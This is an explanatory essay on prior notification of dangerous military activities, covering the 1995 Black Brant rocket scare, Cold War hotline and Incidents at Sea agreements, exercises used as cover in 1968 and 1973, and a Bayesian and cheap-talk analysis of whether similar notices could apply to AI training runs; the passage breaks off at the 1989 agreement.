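# Prior notification of dangerous military activities, and whether it could work for AI

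## What prior notification is and how it began

Prior notification means that one state tells another about a permitted military activity before it begins. The activity is usually one that could be mistaken for the start of an attack, such as a missile test, a large exercise or live firing at sea. States have exchanged such notices since the Cold War. A notice can help a radar operator who sees a missile rise and has a few minutes to judge whether it is a test.

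Russian radar crews were in that position at dawn on 25 January 1995, when a four-stage rocket rose above the horizon off Norway's northwest coast. It was the Black Brant XII, a joint Norwegian and US research rocket built to study the northern lights, and it was bigger than any of the 607 scientific rockets Norway had launched since 1962. David Hoffman reconstructed the morning for the Washington Post, in an article that a US senator entered in the Congressional Record's *NATO Expansion* (1998). The commander of the radar forces explained that a civilian rocket looks practically the same as a nuclear missile in the first part of its flight. The operators knew that they could be reprimanded for a false alarm, but also that a real missile on that path could hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination.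 The general on duty passed the alert upwards because he preferred that to being blamed for a disaster. Within minutes, President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase beside him and his defence minister on the telephone. Hoffman estimated that a Russian president who wanted to retaliate before enemy missiles landed had about eight minutes to decide.

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry had notified neighbouring countries, including Russia, that the rocket would launch between 15 January and 10 February, and had told them where each stage would fall. According to Hoffman, the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. Officials may instead have registered it without anyone noticing how much larger this rocket was than the earlier ones.

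Experts still disagree about how dangerous the morning was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, while Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran a Russian military research institute, saw no danger in it. The Soviet command procedures described in Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, favour the calmer view. The leaders' briefcases transmitted a preliminary command, which made it physically possible for a launch order to reach the missiles. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the leadership might well not have responded to a single missile. Podvig allows that present Russian practice may differ, since the 2020 doctrine mentions a response based on warning data alone. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a mislaid letter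 nearly started a nuclear war, but much better evidence that warning of an unexplained launch can reach a country's leaders within a few minutes.

### Notices, bans, hotlines and alerts

A notification agreement has to set at least a trigger and a lead time. The trigger is the defined event or size of activity that requires notice, and the lead time is the minimum interval between the notice and the activity. For instance, the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile launches requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

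A prior notification agreement does not ban the activity it covers. A state that has promised only to announce its missile tests may conduct as many as it likes, whereas the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A promise to announce tests is therefore easier to make, but it does nothing to shrink a state's arsenal.

A hotline is a standing line between governments, over which they can send whatever they choose, or nothing. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Washington and Moscow used theirs around the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Neither used it in the weeks of mounting tension before the war. During the war they exchanged twenty messages, many of them attempts to arrange a ceasefire, but in one the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours. President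 Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the line is only a conduit, which can calm a crisis or inflame it. Prior notification gives governments far less choice over what to send and when, because they agree years ahead what a notice will contain, and they send notices in calm periods as well as in crises.

The most important distinction for AI is between a notice, which announces a planned activity, and an incident alert, which tells another state that something has already gone wrong. The US-Soviet Accident Measures Agreement of 1971 requires both. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the parties must report at once any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a nuclear detonation. A separate article obliges each of them to announce in advance any planned missile launch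 that will leave its own territory in the direction of the other. Reporting an incident is much harder than announcing a launch that is already scheduled, because the government has to admit a failure quickly, perhaps before it understands what happened. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is for alerts, and it obliges neither government to announce anything in advance.

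All of these arrangements except bans aim to prevent inadvertent war, which neither side intends and which begins through accident, misreading or loss of control. Miller explains that Cold War governments took this danger seriously because a nuclear exchange would be so destructive that a deliberate one seemed unlikely, so any nuclear war would probably start by mistake. Prior notification addresses only one cause of such a war, the misreading of a planned activity. It cannot stop a warning computer from malfunctioning or an officer from exceeding orders.

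Prior notification is a type of confidence-building measure, a step that makes a state's military conduct easier for other states to understand without limiting its forces. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives examples that include inviting foreign observers to exercises, reporting arms transfers and agreeing on how rival navies should behave when they meet. The paper is the proceedings of a workshop that the AI company OpenAI held with a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

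Some of these measures are legally binding under international law, and a party that ignores them violates a treaty. Others are politically binding. A government that breaks this kind of pledge damages its reputation and invites protest, but it doesn't violate a treaty. Shoker and colleagues point out that voluntary measures can draw in states unwilling to stake their full credibility on a treaty, and that governments can revise them more easily as technology changes. The drawback is that governments can also abandon them more easily.

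States now exchange three kinds of notice. Notices of hazardous operations warn ships and aircraft away from an area of sea or airspace, as the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 requires. Notices of missile launches, such as those under the 1988 agreement, give the time and place of a test so that the other side's early-warning crews can expect it. Notices of exercises announce large movements of troops and equipment. The Vienna Document, a politically binding text of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, contains the fullest rules for notices of exercises.

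### From surprise attack to the hotline

Prior notification grew out of the fear of surprise attack. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union was the first to propose specific safeguards, in 1954. President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies" at the Geneva summit in July 1955. To reduce secrecy, each side would let the other photograph its territory from the air, but the two sides never agreed on the plan. A conference of experts on surprise attack met in Geneva in 1958 and ended without conclusive results, though it prompted technical research.

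By then governments worried about false alarms as well as surprise attacks. Early in 1958 the US National Security Council debated a report which forecast that within 12 to 20 years each superpower would be able to annihilate the other. The report called for urgent study of the danger of miscalculation "in estimating whether or not an attack was occurring", according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*. Long-range missiles increased this danger because, as Alberque and colleagues stress, they sharply cut the time leaders had to assess a warning and respond to it. Inspection does little for a leader who needs to know about a particular launch the moment it appears on the screen.

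Proposals for notice followed, at first as small parts of broad disarmament plans. In 1960, five Western governments put forward a plan that included prior warning of missile launches, declarations of launching sites and inspections at those sites. The *Brief Summary--Five Power Working Paper on Disarmament* lists prior warning among the early steps of a programme that was to end with national forces cut to the level needed for internal security. In September 1961, President Kennedy presented the United Nations General Assembly with another programme of general disarmament, which included advance notice of military movements and manoeuvres, and observation posts at transport centres and air bases.

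The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 had no provisions on war by accident or miscalculation, but in July Moscow added amendments calling for advance notice of substantial military movements, an exchange of military missions and better communication between heads of government. Both superpowers had now proposed similar measures, but no agreement followed. According to FAS, this was mainly because the Soviet measures were inseparable from the rest of Moscow's disarmament programme, so neither side could have notice without settling everything else first. The amendments also coupled notice with a ban on manoeuvres by the forces of two or more states, which would have stopped NATO from training as an alliance.

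The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to war, changed the approach. Some messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took many hours to arrive during the crisis. On 12 December the United States submitted a working paper on reducing the risk of war "through accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication" to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. It proposed advance notice of major military movements, an exchange of military missions, observation posts at places such as ports, railway stations and road junctions, and a direct communications link, among other measures. Most of these ideas were familiar, but the offer to adopt them as a group or one at a time was new.

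The American drafters also gave a reason for notice that still holds. They thought "sudden and unexplained changes in the military situation" could lead to war, especially during a crisis, when a country might misjudge a change and respond quickly and disproportionately. Notice explains the change without preventing it. The drafters also expected notice to work better with some means of checking it, and suggested that observation posts would be more useful alongside advance notification.

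On 5 April 1963 Moscow accepted one item on the list, the communications link, and on 20 June the two governments signed the Hotline Agreement, which Miller describes as their first bilateral arms control agreement. The link connected teletype terminals in the two capitals and went into operation on 30 August. The White House statement issued on the day of the signing, Kennedy (1963), called it "a limited but practical step forward" and expressed hope that wider measures would follow.

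On 16 August 1963 the US delegate in Geneva, C. C. Stelle, reminded the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the American list had included advance notice and military missions as well as the hotline. The committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-Second Meeting* (1963) shows him pressing for the missions and offering to accept observation posts on their own if Moscow would explain how it wanted them to operate. The Soviet delegate, S. K. Tsarapkin, then argued for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact and for a freeze or cut in military budgets. One likely reason the hotline went through alone is that it didn't require either government to reveal anything about its forces, while every notice of troop movements would. A duty to announce missile launches came only with the Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, and it applied only to launches aimed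 in the other party's direction.

### What there might be to notify in AI

Applying prior notification to AI requires a few technical terms. An AI model acquires its abilities in a training run, a computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers using vast amounts of data. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and ten thousand such chips together perform a little under 10²⁶. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and it usually comes from a very large run. After training, the developer may use the model within its own organisation (internal deployment), before or without making it available to outsiders (public deployment). A rival government can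 test a publicly deployed model like any other user, but it may not know that an internally deployed one exists.

The participants in the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop thought AI could contribute to accidents, escalation and wars nobody wanted, so they drew up a list of confidence-building measures. The list includes crisis hotlines and incident sharing, but not notice of a training run or a deployment.

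The comparison with missiles fits AI poorly in several ways. Russian radar detected the Norwegian rocket immediately, and because it resembled a weapon, Russia had to judge it within minutes. A training run goes on for weeks inside a building, and a foreign government may learn of it late or never. A developer could give the size and date of a run in advance with some confidence, but could be much less sure of what the model will be able to do, since, as Shoker and colleagues observe, new capabilities often come to light only in testing after training. The slower pace removes the pressure to decide in eight minutes, but it also gives suspicion more time to build. The open question is whether AI developers or their governments do anything that a rival could mistake for preparation for an attack, and that a few facts sent in advance would explain.

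## How a notice changes what a rival believes

A few facts sent in advance help only if they change what the other side concludes when the activity begins. A radar crew that sees a missile rise has two explanations to choose between, a test and an attack. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to weigh them. The crew starts from how common each kind of launch is. It then asks how often each kind would come with the evidence in front of it, which here is a notice or the lack of one. If tests nearly always come with a notice and attacks never do, a launch without one should worry the crew more, and the rule gives the amount:

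odds of attack after the evidence = odds before it × (share of attacks with such evidence ÷ share of tests with such evidence)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, because it turns up equally often in both cases.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a country conducts 20 missile tests a year, and that its rival estimates the rate of attack at one per thousand years. Both numbers are invented. For simplicity, an attack here begins with a single missile that looks exactly like a test on radar.

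Without notices, the rival's radar crews expect 20 harmless launches and 0.001 attacks in an average year, so the chance that any one launch is an attack is about 1 in 20,000.

Now the two countries agree to announce their tests. The testing country does so 98% of the time, and no attacker sends a notice. In an average year the crews see 19.6 announced launches, which they can stop worrying about because all of them are tests. They also see 0.4 unannounced tests, or two every five years. The chance that an unannounced launch is an attack is now 0.001 in 0.401, or about 1 in 400. That is about 50 times higher than before, because every attack comes without a notice but only 2% of tests do (1 ÷ 0.02 = 50).

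The agreement hasn't changed how often attacks happen. The crews used to spread their suspicion over 20 launches, and now they direct all of it at the few that nobody announced. Better compliance makes each unannounced launch more suspicious. If the testing country announced 99.9% of its tests, an unannounced launch would have about a 1 in 21 chance of being an attack. If it announced only half of them, the chance would be 1 in 10,000. Poor compliance therefore makes a missing notice less alarming, though it also makes the notices that do arrive less reassuring. A notice that never reaches the radar crew, as happened with Norway's in 1995, has the same effect as one that nobody sent. Two states with an excellent record therefore need a quick way to ask about a launch that neither expected.

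Notices exchange many small worries for a few large ones, and whether that is a gain depends on how much worry it takes to make the rival act. Suppose that the rival's generals put their forces on alert whenever the chance of attack passes 1 in 1,000. In calm times, no launch reaches that level without notices, so the agreement makes things worse by adding a false alarm every two and a half years, when a test goes unannounced. In a crisis that raises the expected rate of attack a hundredfold, to 0.1 a year, the result reverses. Without notices, every launch has a 1 in 200 chance of being an attack, and every launch sets off an alert. With notices, only the rare unannounced launch does, although the chance that it is an attack is 1 in 5. On these numbers, notices are useful in a crisis, which is also when a missed notice is most dangerous.

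Real crews have more to go on than this, since they can see how many missiles are in the air and where they are heading, but their numbers are much less certain. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats such probabilities as degrees of belief and warns that they may be fuzzy when there is little evidence behind them. Nobody can estimate the rate of nuclear attack by counting past cases. This doesn't affect the factor of fifty, which doesn't depend on that rate. But the factor assumes that attackers never send notices, and an attacker has an obvious reason to send one.

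### Why anyone should believe a notice

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it does not itself help or harm the speaker. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when a listener can learn from such statements, using the example of a firm that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can take her word. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim to be able either way, and the firm learns nothing. A claim is informative on its own when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true.

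The statement "this is a test" fails that condition on its own, so a notice needs something more. A government that is attacking wants its rival to believe the statement just as much as a government that is testing a missile does.

A notice is credible partly because the other side can check its details. If it gives a launch site, a period of time and an area where the missile will fall, the other side can compare these with what its own sensors show. If the missile rises from somewhere else or turns towards the capital, the other side will know within minutes that the notice was false. A false notice also tells the victim when and where to look. And a notice of one test flight could not plausibly cover the large salvo that an attacker would need to destroy another country's nuclear forces.

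Repetition also makes notices more credible. *The Might of the Pen (2003)* models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that deal with each other repeatedly, so each has a reputation for honesty to protect. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. A government that tests missiles 20 times a year wants its rival to believe every notice, and one false notice would cast doubt on all the later ones. Reputation can discourage small deceptions, but it is a weak restraint on the lie that matters most, because a government about to start a nuclear war has little reason to care how its enemy will read next year's notices. Protection against that lie has to come from details the other side can check.

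An agreement to notify also makes silence informative. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally prefers to keep what she knows to herself, whatever it is, so her silence reveals nothing. Similarly, if a state keeps all its missile tests secret, its rival can't infer anything from the lack of a notice. Once the state has promised to announce its tests, and has a record of doing so, the lack of a notice is evidence that no test is planned.

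Farrell and Rabin explain that someone who wants to exaggerate only a little can still convey some information, provided that the statements are vague. If the only choices are "low", "medium" and "high", the smallest available lie may be too big to be worth telling. A government that wants an exercise to look slightly smaller than it is might therefore report a broad size range honestly but understate an exact headcount.

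Farrell and Rabin also observe that people in practice start from the ordinary meaning of what they hear, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A deceiver relies on the listener not asking this. Farrell and Rabin suspect that people lie less than game theory predicts, and also question each other less.

### Exercises as cover for an attack

In early 1968 Alexander Dubček, the new Communist leader of Czechoslovakia, began liberal reforms that alarmed Moscow. The CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, a history of the crisis with declassified documents, describes how Soviet commanders used a series of exercises to mask a build-up against the country. Foreign troops entered Czechoslovakia on 31 May for manoeuvres due to begin on 20 June. The manoeuvres ended in June, but Soviet troops stayed. On 23 July Moscow announced a large supply and transport exercise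 in the western Soviet Union, and two days later it announced an air defence exercise. On 30 July it announced that the supply and transport exercise now extended to East Germany and Poland. That day, the US embassy in Warsaw received reports of Soviet troops moving into Poland.

The supply exercise worried American analysts most. It recalled reservists, requisitioned civilian transport and mobilised forces from Latvia to Ukraine, all of which an invasion would also require. Late on 20 August, the last day of the air defence exercise, Soviet airborne troops seized Prague airport. About 250,000 men in 20 divisions then invaded.

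The announcements did not hide the army. By early August CIA analysts had concluded that the Soviet high command was ready to intervene if the political leaders wanted it to. It was still unclear whether the leaders wanted to intervene, and most American analysts expected restraint. According to the CIA history, the Soviet leaders did not decide to intervene until 18 August, so even an entirely honest announcement in July could not have revealed the decision. A notice can describe what forces are going to do on a given date, but a government may change its mind once the forces are in position.

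Egypt used the same method more patiently in 1973, when it wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had occupied since the 1967 war. According to The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026), the Egyptian army exercised near the Suez Canal from May to August, and each time Israel prepared for battle. As these harmless drills became routine, Israel lowered its guard.

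The spring alarm did further damage by making Israeli military intelligence officers more confident in the autumn. A well-placed Egyptian source had told Israel that war would begin in mid-May, and they had judged this very unlikely and turned out to be right. Brookings' *Enigma*, an account of the intelligence failure, reports that many artillery units and much of the bridging equipment for crossing the canal stayed near the front after the May exercise ended, which should have troubled the officers.

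The Egyptian press reported that the last exercise, Tahrir 41, would run from 1 to 7 October. Egypt called up reservists and moved ammunition to the canal. On 4 October it began to send reservists home and gave leave to soldiers who wanted to go on pilgrimage, knowing that Israel was watching the pilgrims. Almost nobody taking part could have given the plan away. The Israelis later surveyed 4,000 captured soldiers, and only one had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th.

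At a meeting with Prime Minister Golda Meir on 3 October 1973, the head of research in Israeli military intelligence explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and recalled that his service had been right in May. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* says the service maintained that Egypt was holding its annual exercises. The United States Intelligence Board's *Combined Watch Report* (1973), dated 4 October, also referred to Egyptian "exercise activity" and called a major war unlikely in the immediate future. Yet a CIA report from mid-September had already described Syrian troop movements as preparations for war disguised as training, part of a joint operation with Egypt. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) says it was reasonable to see the same drills as in earlier years, but the official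 post-mortem of December 1973 called the American analysts' conclusions "starkly" wrong. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, a day before the exercise was due to end, and five Egyptian infantry divisions moved against 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts along the canal.

The exercise worked as a cover story partly because Israel already thought an attack absurd. Brookings blames Israel's surprise mainly on a belief the Israelis called "the concept", that the Arab states would not start a war they were bound to lose. In terms of Bayes' rule, Israeli analysts began with an estimated chance of attack so close to zero that even strong evidence barely moved it. On 5 October Soviet aircraft began flying the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria, which made no sense if Egypt was only exercising, but the Israeli estimate stayed the same. Egyptian planners had also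 tried to reinforce the concept. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* explains that they wanted both to conceal their preparations and to convince Israeli intelligence that the Arab states had no inclination to fight.

### The example with a dishonest attacker

Governments still disguise preparations for war as training, as Russia did before February 2022, so the missile example should include an attacker who lies. In this version, the invented numbers stay the same, but the attacker sends a false notice half the time.

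| Assumption | Chance that an announced launch is an attack | Chance that an unannounced launch is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No notices | does not apply | 1 in 20,000 |
| 98% of tests announced, attackers never send a notice | 0 | 1 in 400 |
| 98% of tests announced, attackers send a false notice half the time | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 98% of tests announced, attackers always send a false notice | 1 in 19,600 | 0 |

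If an attacker lies half the time, a notice only halves the chance of attack, from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 39,000, whereas before it removed the danger completely. A missing notice is also only half as strong a warning. If attackers sent notices as often as testers do, 98% of the time, notices would carry no information. The value of the arrangement therefore depends heavily on the share of would-be attackers who would lie, which nobody can observe.

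For a missile test, that share is probably low, because radar can quickly expose the lie. Exercises are much better cover, because an army preparing to invade has to move troops, fuel and ammunition towards the border, as does an army on manoeuvres. Its conduct can therefore match the notice until it attacks. Often the best available check is whether the forces and equipment leave afterwards. In both 1968 and 1973, some stayed in place after an exercise had ended, and a notice with a firm end date would have made that easier to challenge. But a withdrawal can also mislead. The last Soviet troops from the June 1968 manoeuvres left Czechoslovakia on 3 August, and the Johnson administration relaxed, less than three weeks before the invasion.

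### Whether notices create calm or reflect it

Some scholars argue more broadly from such cases that confidence-building measures work only between states that already want calm. Governments that fear war sign the agreements and keep them, but would probably have behaved cautiously anyway. A government that wants to change the situation by force either stays out or signs and cheats. Notices would therefore be more common where there is more peace, even if they had no effect. The measures also don't resolve the causes of a conflict, such as a dispute over land, and can distract diplomats from them. Notices may even do harm, since a hostile government can use an honest one to find a target. In the case of AI, a rival might use a notice to sabotage a project preventively.

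The Stimson Center's *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (1998) notes that interest in confidence-building measures spread to many regions outside Europe after the Cold War, and refers readers to Marie-France Desjardins for a highly critical view of how widely people had begun to use the term. The historical record partly supports the sceptics. Alberque and colleagues found that broad and intrusive notification systems often failed because the parties lacked shared security interests, while modest and clearly defined agreements between two states lasted.

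The arithmetic makes the sceptics' argument more precise. A notice changes almost nothing between friends, because the chance of attack is already so low. It is also worth little against a determined aggressor, who will lie. Neither limit applies to the large group of rivals who distrust each other and might fight one day, but who have no attack planned for this week and would hate to start a war by accident.

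*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes confidence-building measures as Cold War tools for partners and adversaries with a shared interest in avoiding accidental and inadvertent war. Rivals can share that interest without being friendly, and it may be strongest when relations are bad. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Alberque and colleagues regard the 1988 agreement on missile launches as a model of technical cooperation that can survive extreme political tension, which suggests that such agreements don't simply depend on good relations.

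The survival of a notification agreement doesn't prove that it works, however, because two governments could keep exchanging notices out of habit while neither pays attention to them. Successes are also hard to document. When a radar crew sees a launch, finds it on the list and does nothing, historians have no near-disaster to write about. The evidence that notices cause stability is therefore thin, and comparing states that signed with states that didn't won't improve it much.

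The sceptics have good reason to deny that notices can reconcile enemies or stop a planned invasion. Their case is weaker for misread tests, where each side need only want the other not to misunderstand. A notification agreement has some use even against an aggressor, who must either send no notice, which raises suspicion, or send a false one, whose details the victim can check. But Egypt's success in 1973 shows that a false notice may carry little risk when the victim is reluctant to check it.

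## Notice of hazardous operations at sea and in the air

Warships of rival states often operate within sight of each other, where a captain may have only moments to judge an approaching ship or aircraft. In the 1960s American and Soviet crews deliberately made such encounters more dangerous. The Soviet Union had little ocean-going navy until it began building ships intensively that decade. Alberque and colleagues describe how its ships then disrupted American and allied exercises, pushed other vessels off course ("shouldering") and shone lights at their bridges to blind the crews. American ships behaved similarly. The historian David Winkler blames these encounters on the Soviet build-up, the Vietnam War and the resulting closeness of the two fleets (U.S. Naval Institute, *Revisit Incidents at Sea*).

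Encounters in the air had been deadlier. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII* (2018) quotes Winkler's estimate that mostly one-sided air duels killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators between 1945 and 1960.

On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed off Norway while flying dangerously low over the American aircraft carrier USS Essex. Alberque and colleagues think the crash came close to starting a conflict. Commanders in Moscow might have assumed that the carrier had shot the bomber down.

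The United States had already proposed talks in March 1968, two months before the crash, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970. The first round opened in Moscow on 1 October 1971 and the second in Washington on 17 May 1972. On 25 May, during President Nixon's summit in Moscow, Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Alberque and colleagues put the negotiation at less than seven months, although these dates make it nearly eight. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, counts only two nine-day sessions and attributes the speed to naval staffs discussing practical matters away from political attention. The approaching summit must also have helped by giving both sides a deadline.

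The hardest question was how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed distances, while the Americans wanted general rules of good conduct based on the existing international rules for avoiding collisions. The Soviets gave way on the promise that the two sides would return to the issue, but they never settled it. In 2016 the chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee still complained that the agreement specified no distances.

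The Naval Institute article suggests that it may be time to set fixed minimum distances. Radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure. An American captain is obliged to act in self-defence against "hostile intent", but this is hard to judge when a jet is passing at deck level. A fixed limit would make violations easier to prove, but a pilot could fly right up to it and claim to have kept the rules.

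### What the 1972 agreement requires

Most of the agreement regulates conduct. Article III deals mainly with ships. According to the summary in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), they must stay well clear of each other and must not disrupt the other side's formations or hinder ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. They may watch each other, but only from a distance that avoids any risk of collision. They must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes in a mock attack, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Article IV requires pilots to approach with great caution and forbids them to stage mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

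Crews must also signal what they are about to do. A carrier signals before it begins to launch or land aircraft, and ships signal when submarines are exercising in the area. These signals are a form of prior notification, but they reach only nearby vessels, perhaps only minutes ahead.

Article VI requires each side to give longer notice, as a rule three to five days, of any planned action on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft in flight. This duty depends on physical danger, regardless of the operation's size or military purpose. The words "as a rule" allow shorter notice in exceptional cases. Each side sends the warning over the ordinary radio broadcasts to mariners, so a Soviet captain and the skipper of a fishing boat would receive it in the same way.

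Article VII requires the two navies to exchange information about collisions, damage and other incidents between their ships and aircraft. The US Navy gives its information to the Soviet (now Russian) naval attaché, an officer posted to the embassy in Washington, and the Soviet (now Russian) navy gives its information to the American attaché in Moscow. This route lets naval officers handle a complaint before it becomes a dispute between foreign ministries.

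Article IX requires the two sides to meet at least once a year to review how the agreement is working. The agreement also created a committee to study fixed distances and other practical measures. The committee's first meeting led to a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which each side promised not to make mock attacks on the other's non-military ships.

### From a firing plan to a broadcast warning

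For example, a destroyer might plan to practise gunnery in the Norwegian Sea on a Thursday from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. To prepare the notice under Article VI, its planners would draw a box on the chart large enough to contain any shell that misses the target, with a margin for error. To meet the usual lead time, they would have to issue the warning between the preceding Saturday and Monday.

The warning has to reach sailors and pilots, who use separate systems. Alberque and colleagues explain that notices to airmen, or NOTAMs, come under the 1944 convention on international civil aviation, while warnings to ships grew out of the convention on safety of life at sea. Guidance from the International Hydrographic Organization, or IHO, divides a warning to ships into standard parts, including the chart number, a key subject, a geographical position, further remarks and when to cancel the warning. In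 the example, the position is the four corners of the box and the remarks contain Thursday's hours.

Once the warning is broadcast, a merchant ship's navigator can mark the danger area on the chart and plot a course around it. A pilot finds the equivalent notice while preparing a flight and can avoid the same area. The warning ends when the firing ends.

Neither notice has to identify the hazard. The key subject can be as general as "hazardous operations", and the notice need not name the ship, the weapon or the purpose of the exercise. This matters little to sailors and pilots, who will avoid the zone whether shells or missile parts are going to fall into it. But a foreign navy also wants to know what the activity is, and the notice is good evidence only of where and when something dangerous will happen. Analysts can sometimes guess from the shape of the zone, because a long strip far out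 in the ocean suggests a missile test. The 1988 agreement on missile launches, which cites the 1972 agreement in its preamble, removes the need to guess for the largest missiles.

The other side's intelligence ships can also use a warning to learn where and when an operation will take place. Foreign ships may come and watch, because the high seas remain open to everyone and a warning does not close the area. If they do, the rules of conduct require them to keep a safe distance.

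### How the annual review works

When one navy accuses the other of breaking the rules, it can protest to the other side's naval attaché, as the US Navy did in 1980. That spring the United States sent the USS Harlan County, a landing ship, to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Relations were already very bad because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations between 11 and 18 April. Its officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and two more incidents followed before the end of the month.

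The next review was due to begin in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, and another senior officer recommended letting him delay it by ninety days. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and insist on renegotiating the whole agreement. Cifrino also pointed out that the review existed so each side could seek redress for violations, and the Americans now had violations to raise. The Americans went to Moscow as scheduled.

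The Americans showed their displeasure by declining lavish entertainment outside the capital. This annoyed the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The austerity continued into 1981, when the Americans took Soviet visitors to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia, rather than to New York and Newport as in 1979.

The meetings stayed cordial, and they changed what crews did. In 1983 John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had also complained about how American aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers approaching US exercises, and the Americans changed their procedures.

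### Whether incidents became rarer

Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The Federation of American Scientists quotes him without any figures, and he was not a neutral judge of an agreement that the US Navy helped to run. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018) reports that Winkler lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. Winkler's history runs to 2016, so this is about seven a year. We would need a count for the 1960s using the same definition to tell whether incidents fell.

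The totals also depend on how carefully crews report. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (March 2022) acknowledged that commands were underreporting incidents with Russia, which weakened the American position at the annual reviews. It instructed commands to assess every recorded interaction for violations and to report an event when in doubt. Such an instruction can raise the count even if Russian behaviour stays the same.

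If incidents did become rarer, the agreement may not have been the only cause. The Hampton Roads museum reports that air incidents with the Soviets fell sharply once American reconnaissance satellites were working, because aircraft no longer had to do all the spying. The first of those satellites returned photographs in 1960, twelve years before the agreement. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, which removed one cause of the crowding at sea. The two governments were also trying to improve relations and signed nearly a dozen agreements at the 1972 summit, so Soviet leaders had good reason to restrain their captains even without a naval accord.

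Better relations cannot be the whole explanation, though, because relations had collapsed by 1980 and Lehman was still reporting fewer incidents in 1985. Lehman also described particular practices that stopped after a review, which is better evidence than a falling total because it links the change in behaviour to the agreement.

That evidence supports the rules of conduct and the annual review, but it has little bearing on advance notice. The disputes that Winkler and the Naval Institute describe were about harassment, close passes and collisions, not missing warnings to mariners. Broadcast warnings very probably keep ships and aircraft out of firing areas, but the aviation convention already provided for notices to pilots, so some of that benefit would exist without the 1972 agreement.

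The agreement also cannot prevent deliberate provocation. In April 2016 Russian Su-24 attack aircraft repeatedly flew close to the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. They came within an estimated 30 feet, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016), and left wakes in the water around the ship. That June the two sides met in Naples and reaffirmed the agreement.

### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

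The 1972 agreement covers only the high seas, so it did not apply in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped American ships that were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The two countries negotiated a separate statement on such passages. They also made a broader agreement covering their forces wherever they operated close together in peacetime, including on land.

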